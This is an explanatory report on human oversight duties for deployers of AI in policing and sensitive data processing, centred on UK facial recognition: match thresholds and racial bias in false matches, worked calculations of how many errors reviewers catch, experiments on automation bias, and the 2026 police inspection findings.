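# Human oversight duties for deployers of AI in surveillance and sensitive data processing

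## What is human oversight of AI in surveillance and sensitive data processing?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system. Police forces, benefits agencies and employers use such systems to recognise faces, flag suspicious claims and track staff, and an error can cause someone to lose their liberty, income or job. The EU AI Act therefore requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, which include most biometric identification and many police uses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign to particular people, who need the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so formal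 approval that has no effect on the outcome would count for little.

### Deployers and providers

An AI system usually involves two organisations, a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In British policing, the deployers are the police forces. The providers include NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

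Duties are split between providers and deployers because each controls things the other cannot. A provider chooses the images that train the software and can replace a weak algorithm with a better one. A deployer chooses whom to look for, how close a match has to be, which staff check the results and what happens to a person afterwards. The provider's improvements also have no effect until the deployer installs them. Cognitec told Biometric Update, in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that later versions of its product were more accurate and much less biased, but the national police database was still running version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current.

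The split also assumes that deployers understand what they have bought. *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (Police Professional, 2026) reports a warning from William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, that some forces do not. There can also be more than one deployer. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, bought the Cognitec algorithm, and individual forces run the searches.

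### The main uses, and what makes data sensitive

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people in real time. The Home Office's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes an alert in London that led officers to a man wanted for two rapes. Retrospective facial recognition searches a database for a face from an existing image, such as a CCTV still. South Wales Police used it to find and arrest, within 48 hours, a man who had followed a woman off a bus and attacked her.

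Other systems produce a score for each person or case. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score childcare benefit applications and sent high-scoring ones to staff for checking. Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, used a tool that sorted arrested people by their risk of reoffending within two years. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a score for the child's likelihood of later entering foster care. Amazon's French warehouses used workers' handheld scanners to log each person's idle time.

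Much of this uses sensitive data, meaning personal data whose misuse does unusual harm, including biometric, health, ethnic and criminal-record data. If someone's facial data is stolen, they can't change their face as they would a password. An arrest record can follow someone for years even if the police had the wrong person. Organisations therefore tend to write separate rules for such data. Immigration Enforcement, the Home Office command that pursues immigration offences, listed dedicated policies on special-category data, criminal convictions and "sensitive processing" in its *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document V1.0*.

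### A retrospective search, step by step

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton and held him for almost ten hours on suspicion of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, traced the arrest to a retrospective facial recognition search by Thames Valley Police.

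Such a search begins with a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. An investigator takes it from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera and sends it to a trained operator, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The operator can prevent an error at this stage by refusing a bad picture, but police inspectors found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's account of the inspection.

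The software then locates the face, converts its features into a numerical template and compares it with the templates in the Police National Database, a shared library of more than 19 million custody photographs. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and the photographs with the highest scores form a candidate list. Nobody intervenes while this runs, but people have already set the maximum number of candidates and the threshold, the score a photograph must reach to count as a possible match.

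The threshold matters most when the person in the probe image is not in the database. Every candidate is then wrong, and only the threshold can keep the list empty. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory measured the threshold's effect on the Cognitec algorithm, using pictures of 401 volunteers and a test database of about 180,000 custody photographs. In the table, a false match is a search for someone absent from the database that returned at least one candidate.

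| Threshold | Correct person found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

Moving from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the rate of correct matches by less than one percentage point but multiplies false matches by twelve. The table is a better guide to this trade-off than to the error rate of an actual police search, because the volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, and the real database is about a hundred times larger, so a stranger has many more chances to resemble someone in it.

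Police leaders have already faced that trade-off. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained of lost leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The figures do not show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold forces now use.

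Once the candidate list arrives, the operator compares the faces by eye and can reject them all or pass one to the investigating officer. This check is difficult because the software has picked the closest resemblances from millions of photographs, so even a wrong candidate may well look like the suspect, and the operator can judge only by resemblance.

The investigator has more information to draw on. Police guidance treats a match as intelligence, a lead that needs other evidence before anyone acts on it. An investigator can ask where the candidate lives, where they were on the day and whether anything else ties them to the scene. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Gould (2026) lists the warning signs that officers missed: the distance, the lack of any conviction, and a custody photograph more than four years older than the crime. Gould is Choudhury's solicitor,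 so this is one side's case. Thames Valley Police denies that the arrest was unlawful and says that it rested on the investigating officers' own visual assessment. If so, officers did check the match but failed to catch the error.

The arrest was another chance to catch the mistake. Hampshire officers, acting at Thames Valley's request, took Choudhury into custody even though he offered them evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. By his account, the Thames Valley officers who came to interview him said they knew he was not the suspect once they had compared the footage with his picture. His photograph was in the database only because he had been wrongfully arrested in 2021, when he was the victim of an attack, and the police now hold a second photograph of him.

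### How a live alert differs

With live facial recognition the police start from a watchlist, the set of people they are looking for, and compare every face that passes the camera with it. Watchlists are far smaller than the national database. At the Welsh ferry port of Holyhead in November 2025 they held 1,942 images on one deployment and 4,867 on another, with a threshold of 0.64, according to the transparency record *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*. On the first, cameras scanned 2,038 faces over three days without a single alert. (Scores depend on the algorithm, so 0.64 here is not necessarily laxer than 0.80 on the national database.)

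The quality of the watchlist is a safeguard. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance tells forces to take all reasonable steps to use the most up-to-date or suitable image, and to consider whether a face has aged since the photograph was taken.

When a score passes the threshold, the software alerts officers nearby. One of them then assesses whether to engage with the person, taking account of the person, the system and the surroundings. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* calls this human assessment adjudication. The officer may have only seconds, because the person is walking away. An operator on a retrospective search has more time but only photographs, whereas the officer on the street can ask for a name and identification. A live search can misidentify anyone who walks past, while in a retrospective search the risk falls on people whose pictures the police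 already hold.

A false alert is an output that wrongly identifies or flags a person. A missed alert, as the College of Policing's *Terminology* page calls it, occurs when someone on the watchlist passes the camera without triggering an alert. Raising the threshold makes false alerts rarer and missed alerts more common. Human review can correct only false alerts, since a missed alert gives the officer nothing to review.

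False alerts are rare in London. The Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 10 were false, POST reports. The force scanned more than 3 million faces, so about one face in 300,000 set off a false alert. For an officer who receives an alert, the relevant rate is about one false alert in 200. None of the ten led to an arrest, a police official says in The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). But a false alert can do harm even without an arrest. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says that officers in London detained him for 30 minutes after a wrong live match, until he proved his identity.

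### Three levels of oversight

The operator, the investigator and the officer on the street all carry out human review, which means that a person checks one output before anyone acts on it. An operator reviewing one candidate list at a time would have no way of noticing that a system produces more false matches for one group than for another. At a threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory found false matches in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database, compared with 0.1% for white women.

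Somebody has to watch the running system as a whole and have the power to stop it. Essex Police did this when it paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

Institutional oversight sits above both. It is control by bodies and procedures, and covers who authorises a system, who tests it, who audits its use and who can suspend it. Within the deployer, the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* guidance requires chief officers to set out the policies and operating procedures for their force. Externally, the ICO has audited forces and found compliance "inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The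 Home Office described British oversight as fragmented in its 2025 factsheet, and in November 2026 it announced a new independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction between real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, and stress that information has to pass between these layers. A reviewer who finds a faulty match can free one person, but preventing the next error may take someone with authority over the settings, the training or the software. In Choudhury's case, the information seems not to have been passed on. Wilding and Booth report that Thames Valley Police conceded to him that bias in the technology may have led to the arrest, yet an officer wrote that, with the technology already under strategic review, "I do not feel the need to raise this issue" for wider learning.

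Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, also weakens human review. An officer who has seen a long run of correct alerts has some reason to trust the next one, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at staying vigilant through long periods of passive monitoring. Targets that reward quick acceptance make the problem worse. Some failures to question a match have other causes. Bot Mutiny reports that the police inspectors found investigators who did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Training could correct that misunderstanding more easily than a habit of trust. In experiments, reviewers miss many of a system's errors even when their only task is to find them.

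Assigning a person to monitor the system therefore doesn't settle how a deployer should oversee it. How much human oversight should the deployer keep, when every check takes staff time and catches only some errors? What governance should the system run under, and who outside the deployer should be able to switch it off? When oversight falls short, what consequences should the deployer, the provider and the official who approved the output face, and what should the person they wronged receive?

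## How many of a system's errors can a human check catch?

The results of a human check depend on the alerts that reach the reviewer as well as on the reviewer's skill. For a live camera, five numbers determine what share of the alerts that pass review are correct. They are the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, the share of those people who trigger an alert (the hit rate), the share of other passers-by who trigger one (the false alert rate), the share of false alerts that the reviewer rejects (the catch rate), and the share of true alerts that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

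Let N be the number of passers-by, W the number of them on the watchlist (so that their share is W ÷ N), h the hit rate, f the false alert rate, c the catch rate and r the share of true alerts wrongly rejected. Then:

Share of alerts right after review = W × h × (1 − r) ÷ [W × h × (1 − r) + (N − W) × f × (1 − c)]

The part before the division sign counts the true alerts that survive review. The part after it adds the false alerts that survive too.

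### A worked example

Suppose a million people pass a camera and 100 of them are on the watchlist. If the software detects 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, it raises 90 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only 47% of its alerts are right. A reviewer who keeps 95% of the true alerts and catches 80% of the false ones leaves about 86 true and 20 false, so 81% of the remaining alerts are right. A reviewer who keeps as many true alerts but catches only 30% of the false ones leaves 70 false alerts, and the share that are right rises only to 55%.

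| False alert rate | Right before review | After review, 80% catch rate | After review, 30% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 81% | 55% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 97% | 99% | 98% |

The bottom row uses the rate that London's Metropolitan Police reported for 2024–25. At that rate there are only three false alerts in the million, so nearly all the alerts are correct even after a poor reviewer has checked them. A good reviewer may make more errors than they correct. One who catches 80% of false alerts removes two or three of them but also discards four or five true ones. Whether the review is still worthwhile depends on how the harm of stopping the wrong person compares with the harm of letting a wanted person go.

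The share of alerts that are correct depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist, as well as on the software. If only ten of the million people were on it, the system in the top row would raise nine true alerts and 100 false ones. Only 8% of the alerts would be right, and a reviewer with an 80% catch rate would raise that to 30%.

### The London figures for 2024–25

The Metropolitan Police's 0.0003% is the share of all scanned faces that led to a false alert. The ten false alerts made up about 0.5% of all its alerts. South West Londoner reports that this second rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

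London's alerts were right more often than the 97% in the worked example because its cameras found far more people on the watchlist, nearly 700 per million faces compared with 90 in the example. The force made 962 arrests in the period, but a true alert doesn't always lead to an arrest. Its watchlists also include people such as registered sex offenders, and officers stop them to check that they are obeying court orders.

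The ten false alerts provide rare evidence of how many errors officers catch on the street. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), officers never stopped four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. If officers let all four pass because they looked at them and disagreed with the software, they caught 40% of the errors by eye. The true rate could be lower, since officers may have lost some of the four in a crowd. Officers cleared the other six after talking to them, presumably because they could then use evidence other than a face.

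A conversation helps only if the officer accepts what the person offers. South West Londoner reports that in February 2024, officers demanded fingerprint scans from Shaun Thompson and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

Eight of the ten people were black. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025), the force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The sample is small, but how surprising the imbalance is depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 300 tries if a third of them were black, and about once in 18 if half were.

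The low rate also depends on the match threshold. In Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, Fussey, a professor who has advised the UK government on the technology, disputes the force's reading of its 2023 tests. Those tests found more false matches at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and significantly more of them for black people. The force now uses 0.64, so the tests give no direct evidence of bias at its present setting, but they suggest that lowering it would increase both false matches and the racial disparity in them.

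More recent figures are similar. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, cited 12 false alerts in a year from more than three million faces. The force's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026*, lists 13 confirmed false alerts between January and early September 2026, with watchlists of mostly 17,000 to 18,700 people. False alerts are too rare for one day's record to give a reliable error rate. For example, one of six alerts was false in Cricklewood in August, and none of 25 was false in Brixton in July.

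Such logs cannot show the hit rate, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. The log separates "confirmed" from "unconfirmed" true alerts, so officers apparently did not establish everyone's identity.

### Why retrospective searches depend more on the reviewer

A live facial recognition system raises an alert only when a face is similar enough to one on the watchlist. But a retrospective search without a threshold always returns the closest faces in the database, whether or not the right person is among them.

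The National Physical Laboratory found that, when the person was in its test database, the Cognitec software ranked the correct photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches with no threshold applied. Without a threshold, software this accurate can still return a list of strangers for every suspect whom the police have never photographed.

Suppose investigators run 1,000 such searches and half of the suspects are in the database. About 500 lists have the right person at the top, and 500 contain only lookalikes. A reviewer who keeps 95% of the right lists and catches 80% of the wrong ones passes on about 475 good leads and 100 bad ones, so 83% of the leads are right. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the wrong lists, that share falls to 58%.

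A threshold can screen out more errors than either reviewer. At 0.80, using the laboratory's measured rates, the software would return 495 correct results and about 14 lists containing only strangers, so 97% of its results would be correct before human review. Police searches will be less accurate because they use poorer pictures and a far larger database. Still, the comparison suggests that a deployer who lowers the threshold to get more leads is shifting the work of screening out errors from the software to the reviewer.

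Long lists make that work harder. A reviewer who correctly dismisses 98% of wrong faces, judging each one separately, would clear a list of ten strangers without a mistake 82% of the time, but a list of 50 only 36% of the time. The laboratory's test allowed up to 200 candidates per search, though the laboratory notes that police lists may be somewhat shorter.

British police ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, according to POST. If reviewers had sent investigators the wrong face in 1% of them, the result would have been about 2,500 false leads, compared with ten false alerts from London's live cameras.

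A caseworker can catch most of a fraud detection system's wrong flags and still leave mostly innocent people under suspicion. In a hypothetical benefits system with 100,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent, software flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. This produces 800 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, so 14% are correct. If a caseworker keeps 95% of the correct flags and removes 80% of the wrong ones, 760 correct flags and 990 wrong ones remain, so 43% are correct.

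### When person and machine make the same mistake

The formula multiplies the software's false alerts by the share that the reviewer fails to catch. The result is accurate only if the reviewer's catch rate was measured on the software's own false alerts. A rate measured on ordinary pairs of strangers will be too high if the faces that fool the software also tend to fool people.

If half of the 100 false alerts in the worked example are ordinary errors, of which the reviewer catches 80%, and half are close lookalikes, of which the reviewer catches 30%, then 10 ordinary errors and 35 lookalikes survive. That is 45 errors instead of 20, so the share of alerts that are right after review is 66%, not 81%. Better software can reduce the number of errors and still lower the share of them that the reviewer catches, because the mistakes it stops making first may be the ones a person would have spotted.

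There is some evidence that people and face recognition algorithms make the same errors. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) asked 111 people to rate how alike the faces in 160 pairs looked, and compared the ratings with a modern algorithm's scores. For photographs of the same person, the correlation was 0.54, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none. For photographs of different people, the kind that matters for false alerts, it was 0.43, but the set had only 16 such pairs and the result was not statistically significant.

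People and software therefore seem to make some of the same errors, but not all. Software sometimes matches two people who look obviously different, even people who appear to be of different sexes, and a reviewer can easily reject those matches. Mueller and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Carragher and Hancock placed the machine's errors either on pairs people found easy or on pairs they found hard. The placement made no difference to how well people did with the machine's help. This is surprising if reviewers miss errors mainly because the pairs that are hard for software are also hard for people, and it suggests that the machine's answer itself influences reviewers.

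### Passport staff and candidate lists

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) was the first published test on realistic candidate lists. Although it is more than ten years old, its task is close to what a police operator does in a retrospective search. The researchers used an older version of Cognitec's software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs for each applicant. Participants saw the applicant and eight similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers had replaced one of the eight with the applicant's own earlier passport photograph. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the match or say there was none.

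The 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists as part of their job answered 48.1% correctly, compared with 47.6% for a group of 48 untrained people. Someone who said "no match" every time would have scored 50%.

Seven specialist facial examiners, who spend much of their day on detailed comparisons in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1%. They had a higher catch rate than the other groups, correctly rejecting about 25 percentage points more of the lists with no match. They also found about 18 points more of the real matches. They wrongly answered "no match" about as often as everyone else, so their advantage came from picking the wrong face less often.

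Practice alone does not seem to explain the difference. The reviewing officers averaged 8.2 years in the job and checked about 60 lists a day, yet their accuracy showed no relationship with length of service. Individual accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%.

Part of the difficulty came from the software. In earlier experiments, people had selected the non-matching faces from small collections. In this study, an algorithm selected the closest lookalikes from a whole country's passport photos, and White and colleagues concluded that these were easier to mistake for the applicant. They also estimated that the software and the person checking its results were together about half as accurate as tests of the software alone would suggest.

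Passport officers did better when they compared photographs with a person standing in front of them. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, found that officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs, a catch rate of 86%. Each check involved one photograph and no list of algorithm-selected lookalikes. This is closer to what an officer does when responding to a live alert, although officers on a busy street have less time and the person is moving.

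### How a machine's answer changes the reviewer's

In the passport experiment the software chose the faces but gave no verdict. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, ran an early test of what happens when software does give one. They labelled pairs of faces with the answers of a fictitious algorithm, some of them wrong. People did better on correctly labelled pairs and worse on incorrectly labelled ones, even when told to ignore the labels.

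Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how labels affect people's judgments of whether two faces match. In Maryland, 376 volunteers each judged 12 difficult pairs of faces, with no time limit. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label beside each pair, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the researchers could separate the label's effect from the difficulty of the faces.

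Without a label, volunteers wrongly accepted as matches 19% of the pairs that showed different people, a catch rate of 81%. They accepted 25% when the pairs were labelled "same person", a catch rate of 75%, and 17% when the pairs were labelled "different people". A reviewer always receives a false alert with the equivalent of a "same person" label, so the 75% catch rate is the relevant one.

Volunteers who saw "same person" also kept only 72% of the true matches. With those two rates, the worked example would end with about 65 true alerts and 25 false ones. Again, 72% of the alerts would be right, but the reviewer would have dismissed correct alerts for 25 of the 90 people on the watchlist.

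Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to test whether the labels distracted people from the faces. The theory separates how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes. The volunteers could distinguish matching from non-matching faces about as well with the labels as without them, but after the label "same person", they needed less resemblance to call two faces a match. Simply telling reviewers to look harder may therefore not help, because the volunteers were already looking at the faces.

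Volunteers followed identifications from other people and from a computer equally, though they were more likely to say that they distrusted those from other people. Uncertainty does seem to matter. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the machine's verdict swayed people more when masks hid part of the face. Blurred CCTV images might have the same effect, but the experiment did not test them.

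The most recent experiment used a more accurate system and asked people to answer before they saw the system's answer. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 adults in the United States 78 pairs of faces each, for two, five or ten seconds. After seeing the system's answer, participants gave a final one. The researchers told them truthfully that the system would be right 92.3% of the time, or on 72 of the 78 pairs.

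Seeing the system's answer raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but the system alone would have scored 92.3%. These figures imply that participants ended up rejecting at least one in seven of the system's correct answers, so the 5% in the worked example looks optimistic.

On the six pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer made people less accurate. They abandoned a correct answer for the system's wrong one on 138 of 774 such trials. People who had called their first answer a guess switched in 33% of these trials, and those who had been "definitely" sure switched in 6.7%. Half of the six errors were missed matches rather than false ones, so these figures measure how well people correct a machine in general, not only how often they catch false matches.

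Time pressure affected accuracy on the system's errors less than the researchers expected. Accuracy fell by 44% with two seconds of viewing, 45% with five and 31% with ten, but the differences were not statistically significant. Each condition included only two errors, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

### Rare errors are harder to catch

In most of these experiments, half of the pairs were mismatches. This is efficient for researchers, but a system worth deploying would produce mismatches far less often. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people caught fewer mismatches because they were rarer. People caught 75% of mismatches when these made up half of the pairs, but just over 50% when they made up a tenth.

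Only about one in 200 of London's alerts in 2024–25 was false. If the same effect continues at such low frequencies, reviewers of a very accurate system would have few errors to find and would be more likely to miss each one. More accurate software still reduces the total number of mistakes, but a deployer cannot assume that an 80% catch rate measured in a balanced test will hold in practice.

Mueller and colleagues examined how the display might affect this. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 10% of them mismatches. People judged each pair first on their own and then again with the real output of an algorithm that got every pair right. One group of 54 saw the algorithm's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

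Help from the algorithm improved people's ability to tell faces apart by about the same amount whether they were in the group that saw only its verdict or the group that saw its score. Nobody reached 100% accuracy, although they could have done so by copying the algorithm. Those who saw only the verdict became readier to say "match", which made them more likely to miss mismatches. Those who saw the score shifted less toward "match", because a score close to the threshold showed them that the verdict was uncertain.

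The drift also appeared in answers people gave before seeing the machine's output for that pair, and it was already strong in the first quarter of the trials. A reviewer who judges first may therefore still answer out of habit, formed by earlier verdicts or by learning that most pairs match.

### Which measures raised the catch rate?

The evidence is clearest for using specialist examiners, given the gain of about 25 percentage points in the passport experiment. That result comes from seven people and doesn't show why they were better. They may have had natural talent, or learned from feedback and from working beside other specialists. If talent is the reason, a deployer would do better to test applicants than to train whoever already has the job. White and colleagues recommend such tests because individual differences are large and stable, and testing costs little.

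The case for general training is weaker. White and colleagues found in 2015 that nobody had validated the existing training guidelines for face comparison, and that some recommended methods did not improve accuracy. Feedback on answers and deciding in groups had helped in other experiments. However, Howard and colleagues report that in one study, pairs did no better than their stronger members. This finding is relevant to the EU AI Act's rule that two people must verify certain matches.

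Withholding the machine's verdict raised the catch rate from 75% to 81% in Howard and colleagues' experiment. A deployer can't fully withhold it from a police operator, because a face's presence on the candidate list shows that the software rated it as similar. The deployer could still hide the ranking or mix in faces that the software scored low, though none of these experiments tested either option.

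The evidence on showing people the similarity score is mixed. Mueller and colleagues found that it reduced the bias towards "match", and they recommend displaying the score instead of the verdict alone. But their algorithm made no mistakes, so they did not measure whether the score helps people catch a false alert. It might help them catch errors near the threshold but make them more likely to miss an error the system scored with confidence. In an earlier experiment where people could answer only "same" or "different", Carragher and Hancock found no benefit from adding the score to the verdict.

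Asking reviewers to judge before they see the system's output is an unproven safeguard. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment judged first and still gave up correct answers. Nobody in the experiment saw the system's answer at the outset, so it can't show whether judging first prevented some errors. Recording reviewers' first answers would, however, let a deployer see how often they change them after seeing the output.

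In a stricter form, the examiner never sees the software's answer, and someone else combines the two judgements statistically. Phillips and colleagues tested this in 2018 with forensic examiners and algorithms, and Howard and colleagues cite the results as evidence that such combinations improve accuracy. Hua and colleagues also report that combining independent judgements can be more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. Phillips and colleagues argue that the method works best when the two make different errors, so a deployer would gain less if both misidentify the same lookalikes. The method also suits a forensic laboratory better than the street, where the officer looks at the person only because of the alert.

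Trust in AI seems a poor guide to who will use it well. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, people's trust in AI was unrelated to how much the algorithm improved their answers, and their estimates of their own accuracy were only weakly related to their actual accuracy. Those who did better without the algorithm also made better use of its help.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Reviewers in laboratory experiments can compare only faces. Investigators and officers on the street can also use evidence the software never had, so their checks are less likely to repeat its mistakes. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how many errors a careful investigation would catch. They are a better guide to the operator's check, which relies on resemblance alone.

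In other ways, laboratory tests are easier than the job. The sessions are short, and Fysh and Bindemann cite evidence that people accept more mismatches as a long session goes on. The photographs are often better than a CCTV still. Frauds and false alerts are also much rarer in real work than in experiments. White and colleagues mention an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, whereas half of the lists in their study contained a match.

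A border officer who knows the possible consequences of a mistake may check faces more carefully than an online volunteer, who loses nothing by accepting the wrong one. An officer under pressure to produce arrests may check less carefully.

Face-matching experiments are also a weak guide to systems that score people. A caseworker reviewing a fraud flag has no second photograph to compare and must judge whether someone's circumstances are suspicious. It may take months to find out whether the person committed fraud, and sometimes no one ever does. Until then, the deployer cannot tell whether a caseworker who dismissed the flag caught an error or missed a fraud.

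A deployer could measure the catch rate for faces directly. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff review at work, and the same method would work with known non-matches. A deployer would need about 60 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of around 80% to within ten percentage points. At the rate of false alerts London reported for 2024–25, it would take six years to collect 60 real ones.

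## What happens to human checks when police and public bodies use these systems?

In the year to March 2026, UK police ran 291,341 retrospective facial recognition searches, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarises the inspection that produced these figures. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, inspected police forces and the National Crime Agency and published its findings in November 2026. The inspection did not cover live facial recognition.

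Some investigators mistook a match for evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that others did not always make enough enquiries before acting on a match, and that in a small number of cases officers relied on the result so heavily that they took inappropriate action. About 216,000 searches produced a possible match, so even a failure in one of every thousand would affect more than 200 cases a year.

According to CaraComp, police also did not always log their use of the technology, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. An inspector reading such a file cannot tell whether the operator compared the faces carefully, glanced at them or skipped the check.

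### How many of the matches were wrong?

The 74% figure does not show how many lists contained the right person. That number depends heavily on the threshold, according to the National Physical Laboratory's measured rates. At a threshold of 0.80, a 74% return rate would mean that about 1% of the lists, or some 2,000 in the year, contained only the wrong people. At 0.70, it would mean about 17%, or 36,000 lists.

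Police pictures are worse than the laboratory's and the national database is far larger, so neither number is an estimate of what happened. But they show why a high return rate is not evidence of success. A deployer would have to follow the matches to the end of each investigation to learn how many were right.

Even then, some errors would stay hidden. Alvi Choudhury could point to work meetings in another city, and he has since sought damages. Someone who lives near the scene and spent the evening alone has less evidence of their innocence, and an investigator may never learn that the match was wrong. If an operator rejects the right face, the case may go unsolved, and there is no wrongly accused person to complain. The known wrongful arrests are therefore a minimum count, and nobody can use them to calculate how well human review works.

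The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. An operator who sees one of these photographs in a candidate list can judge whether it resembles the suspect, but cannot tell from the face that the force should no longer hold it, so someone has to remove such photographs before the search.

Police are running more facial recognition searches, partly because the inspectorate has urged them to. The latest figure is 291,341 searches, about 15% more than the total for 2024. In 2025 the inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition and to adopt a rule that they search the national database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). This rule would probably add many cases in which ordinary enquiries have found nobody, and in those cases investigators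 have the least other evidence to check a match against.

Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities", Bot Mutiny reports. Pete Fussey, the former police adviser, pointed instead to investigators who had accepted the computer's suggestions without question. The inspectors partly blamed the law, which they believe has not kept up with the technology and leaves forces unsure what safeguards the public needs.

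### Can human review protect people from a biased algorithm?

When the Home Office published the laboratory's findings of bias in December 2025, the government responded that people would catch the errors. Its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* expressed confidence that "established training, processes and operational practices protect the public" from the bias. It also announced that ministers had asked HMICFRS to inspect, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator. In their November 2026 report, the inspectors found gaps in the training and practices on which the government's response had relied.

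Another reason for doubt is that human review can reduce false matches without reducing the relative disparity between Black and white people. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory found false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the database and 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in it. If operators catch 80% of the errors in both groups, the rates fall to 1.1% and 0.008%. Far fewer people come under suspicion, but a Black person is still more than 100 times as likely as a white person to be wrongly matched. To bring the rate for Black people down to 0.04%, the rate for white people before review, operators would have to catch more than 99% of the false matches for Black people. No group of reviewers in the face-matching experiments came close to that.

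Operators may also catch errors less often for some ethnic groups than for others. Psychologists have long found that people tend to be worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own. Police could test whether this affects their operators by planting known errors in real candidate lists and comparing how often operators catch them for each group.

Raising the threshold would have reduced the bias without relying on operators, but police forces successfully lobbied against the change after it cut the share of searches returning a possible match by three-quarters, Wilding and Boffey reported. Some of the lost lists probably included the right person, who can score poorly in a blurred picture, while the rest contained only strangers. The forces chose to receive these extra lists and have their staff sort them.

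APCC (2025), the association of elected commissioners who oversee police forces, was more critical than the government. It said the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards, and that the lack of evidence of harm in individual cases was due more to luck than to design.

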